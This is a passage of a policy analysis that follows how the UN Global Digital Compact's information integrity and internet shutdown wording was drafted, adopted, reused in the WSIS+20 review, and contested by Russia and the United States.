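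In Rev. 3, states still promised to refrain from shutdowns and to ensure that any restriction on internet services or free expression complied with international law, including "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination". In Rev. 4, the co-facilitators replaced that test with a requirement that restrictions be in "accordance with national legislation, compliant with international law", in the wording DNSRF quotes. DNSRF calls the change a major missed opportunity and suspects a wider trend, since human rights commitments had also become weaker in the UN's talks on a cybercrime treaty.

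The co-facilitators then deleted the second half of the sentence. In the adopted text, states commit to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". Carter described this as a weakening. That is a fair description of the change since July, but less obviously of the change since Rev. 4, because the August wording gave governments a reason to cite their own laws and the adopted commitment has no exceptions.

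The final wording dropped the requirement covering lesser restrictions. A government that blocks a single messaging app or news site during an election can say that it has not shut down the internet or targeted access to it. Under Rev. 3, it would have had to show that the block was lawful, necessary and proportionate, a test governments had already accepted in resolution 76/227 on disinformation. Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the word "refrain" but objected that the Compact's text had no consequences and no reference to international human rights or norms.

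The deletion also makes it harder to argue that the information integrity section's only safeguard, "international law", includes the human rights tests for restricting speech. The shutdown clause had been the clearest evidence for this in the Compact. A lawyer can still point to the human rights commitments in paragraph 23, but that argument takes more steps.

### Criticism in July and August

Civil society groups published their main response, the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact*, after hearing that governments had broken silence. The groups asked for more references to international human rights law, and complained that references to gender equality had disappeared and that the UN's planned advice service on human rights and technology had become weaker. They feared that digital policy would move to New York, where civil society has less access than in Geneva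 or at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to companies, engineers and activists. They also asked how anyone outside government could endorse a text that only states had negotiated.

Konstantinos Komaitis, one of the signatories, was harsher, calling the human rights section "a gift to any country that seeks to evade its human rights obligations" in a remark that Surasky quotes. This seems overstated, because the commitments in paragraph 23 were the same as in Rev. 2 and remain in the adopted text. The complaint fits the August shutdown clause better than the draft Komaitis was criticizing.

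The joint brief contains nothing on the information integrity paragraphs, although the draft under discussion lacked the terms "censorship" and "public interest media". The signatories had limited time and, like the governments, put internet governance first. Press freedom groups had proposed detailed wording for the information integrity section in June, but once the talks were closed and the draft was secret, they had no formal way to defend what they had gained.

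The office of the UN's technology envoy held an open consultation on 22 August. It was the closest thing to a reply, and the first such meeting since May. DNSRF describes it as a series of two-minute statements with no real debate. Rev. 4 came out five days later.

The later text included some of what the signatories wanted. The co-facilitators restored the statement that internet governance is "multi-stakeholder", meaning that governments share it with companies, engineers and civil society, and they gave existing forums a larger part in the follow-up. They made no concession on human rights law. The clause on surveillance and encryption, which the signatories had used as their example, still requires only compliance with "international law". The critics may have had little influence on the changes that were made, since the United States, the EU and others had broken silence and some of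 them wanted the same things.

Specialists who cared mostly about internet governance were fairly relaxed about the result. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, thought Rev. 4 postponed the contentious questions and "should be good enough".

### What states adopted in paragraphs 33 to 36

The section moved from paragraphs 32 to 35 to paragraphs 33 to 36 because the co-facilitators had added a paragraph on the Internet Governance Forum earlier in the text. In the section's first two paragraphs, states recognize that technology can make it easier to manipulate information, and promise to work together to promote information integrity and protect "the integrity of democratic processes". The Tech Policy Press article *Will the UN Global Digital Compact Bring Light to Democracies* praises the Compact for treating information integrity as crucial to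 democracy. The Compact's wording is a little weaker, since states list information integrity and democratic processes as separate aims without saying that one depends on the other.

In paragraph 35, states commit to do five things by 2030:

- introduce courses in digital media and information literacy;
- promote diverse sources of information, by strengthening independent and public media and supporting journalists;
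- provide and spread fact-based information, and make it easier to get;
- promote access to reliable information in crises;
- encourage UN bodies to assess how falsehoods affect the development goals.

Only the first commitment is easy to check, because a country either has such courses or does not, but its stated aim that "all users" should have the necessary skills is unachievable. The other four use verbs such as "promote" and "encourage", so a government could report progress on any of them after doing very little. None of the five has a numerical target, although states accepted figures elsewhere in the Compact, such as a 50 per cent increase in the data available for monitoring the development goals.

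In paragraph 36, states still only ask companies to act. As in June, they ask for openness about how platforms work, data for researchers, and safeguards and labels for AI. They ask only social media platforms for research data, so a company whose chatbot answers questions about an election has no reason to think that request applies to it.

States did not define information integrity, misinformation, disinformation or hate speech. They might have failed if they had tried, given how much they disagreed in 2023. They did not even promise to work on definitions, although they did for data in another part of the Compact.

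The section also has no means of enforcement, which is normal for a non-binding text. States chose not to create a body to monitor it, although they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue for AI and asked for a working group on data. Information integrity relies on the general follow-up, in which the Secretary-General draws up an "implementation map" for the whole Compact. The assessment in paragraph 35 does not fill this gap, because it covers the effects of falsehoods and not the conduct of governments or platforms.

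Perhaps the section's most important omission is a promise by governments not to spread disinformation themselves, which the Human Rights Council had asked for in 2022 and Guterres in 2023. Governments recognize in the section that information can be manipulated, but they do not mention who does it.

On 20 September, Yang (2024), the President of the General Assembly, circulated the Pact, with the Compact annexed, as draft resolution A/79/L.2. Yang wrote that member states' message had been overwhelmingly supportive, and urged all of them to join the consensus at the summit two days later. Russia nevertheless proposed an amendment to the Pact at the summit.

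## Adoption, and what states said about the text then and since

Russia wanted to add one paragraph to the Pact. In it, states would have reaffirmed that the UN must stay out of each country's domestic affairs, a rule in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. They would also have asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its programmes were complying. The official text, the UN General Assembly's *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), lists six sponsors: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on UN meetings, also lists Venezuela.

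The sponsors did not mention information or speech, but the amendment could have affected both. Governments that restrict what their citizens read often call the restrictions a domestic matter, so an evaluation of compliance might have covered UN officials who criticize a false-news law, or the Secretariat's work on its Principles for Information Integrity. This is an inference from the wording, and no one who spoke for the amendment gave such an example.

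Vershinin, who spoke for Russia, introduced the amendment when the summit opened on 22 September. In the official record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), he complains that delegations never negotiated the Pact paragraph by paragraph and that its coordinators alone decided what went in. He would have preferred to postpone adoption and keep talking. The complaint applies less to the Compact, because delegations had gone through that text in readings in the spring, although the co-facilitators still wrote every draft.

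The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Such a motion allows states to set a proposal aside without voting on its content. Mexico and Cameroon spoke in favour of the motion. Mexico said that it would have liked amendments of its own, but that Russia's text had never come up in the negotiations. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that the substance of the amendment had come up and the drafters had ignored it. Belarus also spoke against the motion.

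The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Sudan and the amendment's six listed sponsors voted against it, and China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. Because the vote was procedural, it is weak evidence of what states think about non-intervention, but it suggests that few developing countries were willing to delay the Pact over the issue. Cuba, which had pressed the point about sovereignty for the Group of 77 a year earlier, abstained rather than voting against the motion. Bangladesh, which had wanted digital sovereignty to be a principal concept of the Compact, voted with the majority.

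Yang then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact with its annexes. Nobody requested a vote, and the Compact became part of resolution 79/1.

### What states put on record in 2024

States usually explain their positions immediately after a decision like this, but at the summit they had to do so in their national speeches. Yang invited them to put further views on record at a debate on 7 October.

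Vershinin had said that if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact, "especially" the provisions on disarmament, the participation of non-governmental organizations, and the UN human rights office. The dissociation covers the whole Compact, including the information integrity section, though Russia did not give that section as a reason. Russian diplomats can still say in later negotiations that Russia never agreed to the wording on disinformation.

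The other opponents objected to the Pact in general. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, objected to the lack of consensus and the missing reference to non-intervention. Belarus only asked members to consider the amendment on its merits. None of them announced a dissociation during that exchange. Argentina, which is missing from the list of votes, also rejected the Pact as a whole. President Javier Milei told the Assembly on 24 September that his government dissented from it.

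China took a different line from Russia. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the Compact the day after adoption and said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for digital governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opened the October debate, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). Fu welcomed what the Compact does for AI governance, where China wants all countries to help write the rules. Fu did not mention disinformation or control of content.

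In a passage on peace and security, the EU's representative listed "mis- and disinformation" with cybersecurity among new threats. On the Compact itself, the EU talked about digital divides, money for AI training, and the risk of duplicating work already under way in Geneva. It also said the UN human rights office had a crucial role in carrying out the Compact, nearly the opposite of what Russia had said.

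In its explanation of position, Austria joined the consensus but said that the Pact's paragraphs on disarmament were not agreed language for any existing or future talks, and it repeated its reservations about migration. It made no similar statement about paragraphs 33 to 36, so other diplomats can quote them to Austria as text it accepted.

The United States representative, Lu, said that the Pact and its annexes, which include the Compact, do not create or change any rights or obligations under international law. Lu added that phrases about alignment with international law only show that states want the text to be read consistently with that law. On this view, the safeguard in paragraph 34, "in a manner consistent with international law", is a guide to interpretation and gives governments no new duty to protect speech when they act against false information, and no new power to restrict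 speech.

None of these states objected to the information integrity section in particular. The most likely explanation is that the section committed governments to little and that they cared more about disarmament, development money and who runs the internet. But these states accepted the Compact's undefined terms without saying how they understood them, so their statements will not help settle what "disinformation" means in it.

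### The wording in the World Summit review

The 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva and Tunis in the early 2000s, ended in December 2025. It was an early test of whether the Compact's wording had become agreed language. In the *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (United Nations, 2025), which came out in August, the review's co-facilitators merged paragraphs 33 and 34 of the Compact into one, almost word for word.

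| | Compact, September 2024 | Zero draft of the review, August 2025 | Adopted review text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | promote "information integrity" and address misinformation, disinformation and hate speech | the same | the same |
| List of online harms to counter | includes misinformation and disinformation | the same | leaves them out |
| Internet access | no shutdowns or "measures that target Internet access" | no "undue restrictions", such as shutdowns or "online censorship" | as in the Compact |
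| Media | strengthen "independent and public media" | respect the independence of media | as in the Compact, with a link to information integrity |
| AI | safeguards and labels for AI content | concern about effects on "information integrity" | neither |

In October, the United States (2025) sent back the draft with line-by-line edits. In the paragraph taken from the Compact, it replaced the references to information integrity, misinformation and disinformation with "fraud" and "exploitation". It made a similar change in a paragraph on digital skills, so that people would learn to protect themselves against fraud instead of misinformation. It also wanted states to "recall" the Pact and the Compact in the preamble instead of "reaffirming" them. Recalling the texts would acknowledge them without renewing support for them.

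The United States gave no reasons in the document. A reasonable case for the change is that most legal systems define fraud, while governments have never agreed on what disinformation is and some use the word against their critics. But the narrower term would leave out much of what worried other governments. For example, a state that secretly spreads a false story about an election abroad may not be defrauding anyone of money. "Exploitation" is also hardly more precise than the words it was supposed to replace.

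States did not adopt the American version of the main paragraph. Paragraph 78 of the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), is the same as the corresponding paragraph of the zero draft. In it, states again promised to promote information integrity and to address misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. This is the best evidence that the Compact's wording now counts as agreed language, because it survived a powerful government's attempt to remove it.

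The adopted text omits misinformation and disinformation from another sentence, which the zero draft had copied from the Compact's section on digital trust and safety. In that sentence, states promise to counter a list of online harms. The co-facilitators dropped it in November and restored it on 3 December with both terms still on the list, according to *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Omitting the terms may be an improvement for free expression, because the sentence commits states to "counter" the harms it lists, while paragraph 78 only commits them to cooperate.

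A concern about AI's effects on information integrity was also deleted, as was the mention of misinformation in the paragraph on skills, though states still want people to be able to "identify reliable information". The United States had reserved its position on the whole AI section, and these deletions fit its wishes, but the published drafts do not show who asked for them.

In one case, reusing agreed language weakened the WSIS+20 review text. The zero draft would have had states refrain from "undue restrictions", such as internet shutdowns, unlawful surveillance and online censorship. CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) reports that the co-facilitators replaced this in November with the Compact's clause on shutdowns. The review text therefore lost the word "censorship", as the Compact had in July 2024, and like the Compact it does not cover restrictions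 short of a shutdown.

The paragraph on media became more useful. States wrote that independent and diverse media are "essential to maintaining information integrity", a link they had not made in the Compact. They also called for conditions in which journalists can work without harassment, surveillance or arbitrary detention. In June 2024, press freedom groups had asked unsuccessfully for a promise to protect journalists from online harassment. However, states left out the Compact's requests that platforms explain their recommendation algorithms and give researchers data. They instead asked companies, including social media platforms, to respect human rights in line with existing UN principles, a broader request that gives companies less to do.

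The safeguard in paragraph 78 is still only "international law". Elsewhere in the same resolution, states required surveillance to comply with international human rights law, including necessity and proportionality, which shows that they could agree on the stronger wording. They also reaffirmed the right to freedom of opinion and expression in a separate paragraph. The simplest explanation is that they copied the Compact's sentence whole because reopening it would have been risky.

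Late in the WSIS+20 negotiations, on the evening of 11 December, the co-facilitators circulated their third revision, the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Governments broke silence the next day by objecting to the text. CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape* reports that they challenged 55 of its 127 paragraphs and that the United States said it could not support the document. According to Afnic, which manages France's internet domain, a fourth revision met similar resistance until the President of the Assembly intervened. States adopted the outcome without a vote on 17 December. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* lists an explanation of position by the United States.

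States weakened their support for the Compact in those last days. On 3 December, the preamble of a draft from the United Nations (2025) was still "reaffirming" the Pact and the Compact. Ten days later, the fourth revision from the United Nations (2025) was only "welcoming the convening" of the summit that had adopted them. States kept that wording, which is weaker than the "recalling" the United States had asked for in October. Later in the text, they merely "note" the Compact's approaches to data and AI. They also reused the Compact's sentence on disinformation, but declined to endorse the Compact itself.

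### The United States since January 2025

The American edits reversed a recent policy. In March 2024 the State Department had published a "roadmap" for tackling "the information integrity challenge" in ways consistent with free expression and human rights law. *The Department of State Announces Initiatives to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the roadmap and a separate framework for working with allies against covert foreign campaigns. The American approach was then close to the EU's. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, objects to the vocabulary itself.

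The legal position changed much less. In a 2025 statement to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the United States repeated Lu's point from the year before that the Pact has limited legal effect. Its hostility to the UN's broader programme was new. It rejected all references to the development goals, calling the goals part of "soft global governance inconsistent with U.S. sovereignty". Russia had also appealed to sovereignty against the Pact, and the United States had voted to set Russia's amendment aside. The two governments still want different things. American diplomats object to international pressure to restrict speech, while Russia claims a state's right to control its information space.

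American objections extend to hate speech, which the information integrity section also covers. When it explained its vote on a resolution against racism in July 2026, the United States (2026) said it condemns racial and religious hatred but will not act against it at the expense of free expression, and argued that popular speech rarely needs protection.

The administration has also sought other governments' support for its view. In July 2026 it was circulating a draft declaration on freedom of expression that it hoped leaders would sign on the sidelines of the Assembly in September. According to EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organizations that cites a copy obtained by POLITICO, the draft denounces new laws as endangering free speech in "historically democratic countries". The network calls this an attempt to shield American platforms from European rules. This is a critic's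 account, since fact-checkers have an interest in those rules. Still, the draft would treat platform regulation as the main danger to speech, whereas in the Compact states asked platforms to be more open about how they work.

Other Western governments have kept the term. In the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which oversees UN information work, Britain said it was "deeply concerned" by threats to information integrity that AI is making worse (*The UK is deeply concerned by the growing threats to information integrity*). At the Committee on Information, Britain's spokesperson, Lunin, supported the UN's work to protect information integrity (*The United Kingdom remains steadfast in its commitment to media freedom*).

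### What the UN has done, and the 2027 review

When states adopted the Compact, a Secretariat official told them which paragraphs would or might cost extra money. The official did not list paragraphs 33 to 36, which cover information integrity, so work on the subject has depended mostly on the UN's existing staff and projects.

The most direct follow-up is a series of briefs for officials and campaigners, beginning with the UN Department of Global Communications' *From Principles to Practice* (2025). The department recommends its Global Principles as a resource for governments that want to meet their commitments under the Compact. It also suggests researching the problem, assessing the risk, and then choosing a response. These are suggestions from UN staff that governments don't have to follow.

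The department's brief also defines information integrity as an ecosystem in which "reliable and accurate information is available to all", so that people can take part in public life and exercise their rights. It counts restrictions on press freedom among the threats, along with disinformation and hate speech. A government that jails reporters would therefore be a threat to information integrity, which is helpful for free expression. But states neither wrote nor adopted this definition, so a government can prefer a narrower one without contradicting the Compact.

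In paragraph 35, states encouraged UN bodies to assess how falsehoods affect the development goals. The UN's first Global Risk Report, published in July 2025, comes close to doing this. According to the department, it identified misinformation and disinformation as a top global vulnerability for which the world is badly prepared. But that finding is a judgement about risk and doesn't measure, for example, how much a rumour about vaccines sets back a health programme. The department admits that such research is hard because access to platforms' data varies widely and most studies concentrate on English. The data that states asked platforms to provide in paragraph 36 would help researchers, but a UN brief cannot force companies to hand it over.

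The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, lists the five commitments and three requests to companies on its web page *Information Integrity*. In the World Summit review, states required the ITU and the other UN bodies responsible for the summit's "action lines", or fields of work, to write plans linking these to commitments in the Compact. UN agencies are also to prepare a joint roadmap for the two processes, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly newsletter*.

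The plans for the action lines are due in 2027 at the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Paragraphs 35 and 36 lack targets and indicators. The plans may contain them, but the resolution refers only to "potential" ones and does not require any for information integrity. Governments will hold their high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.
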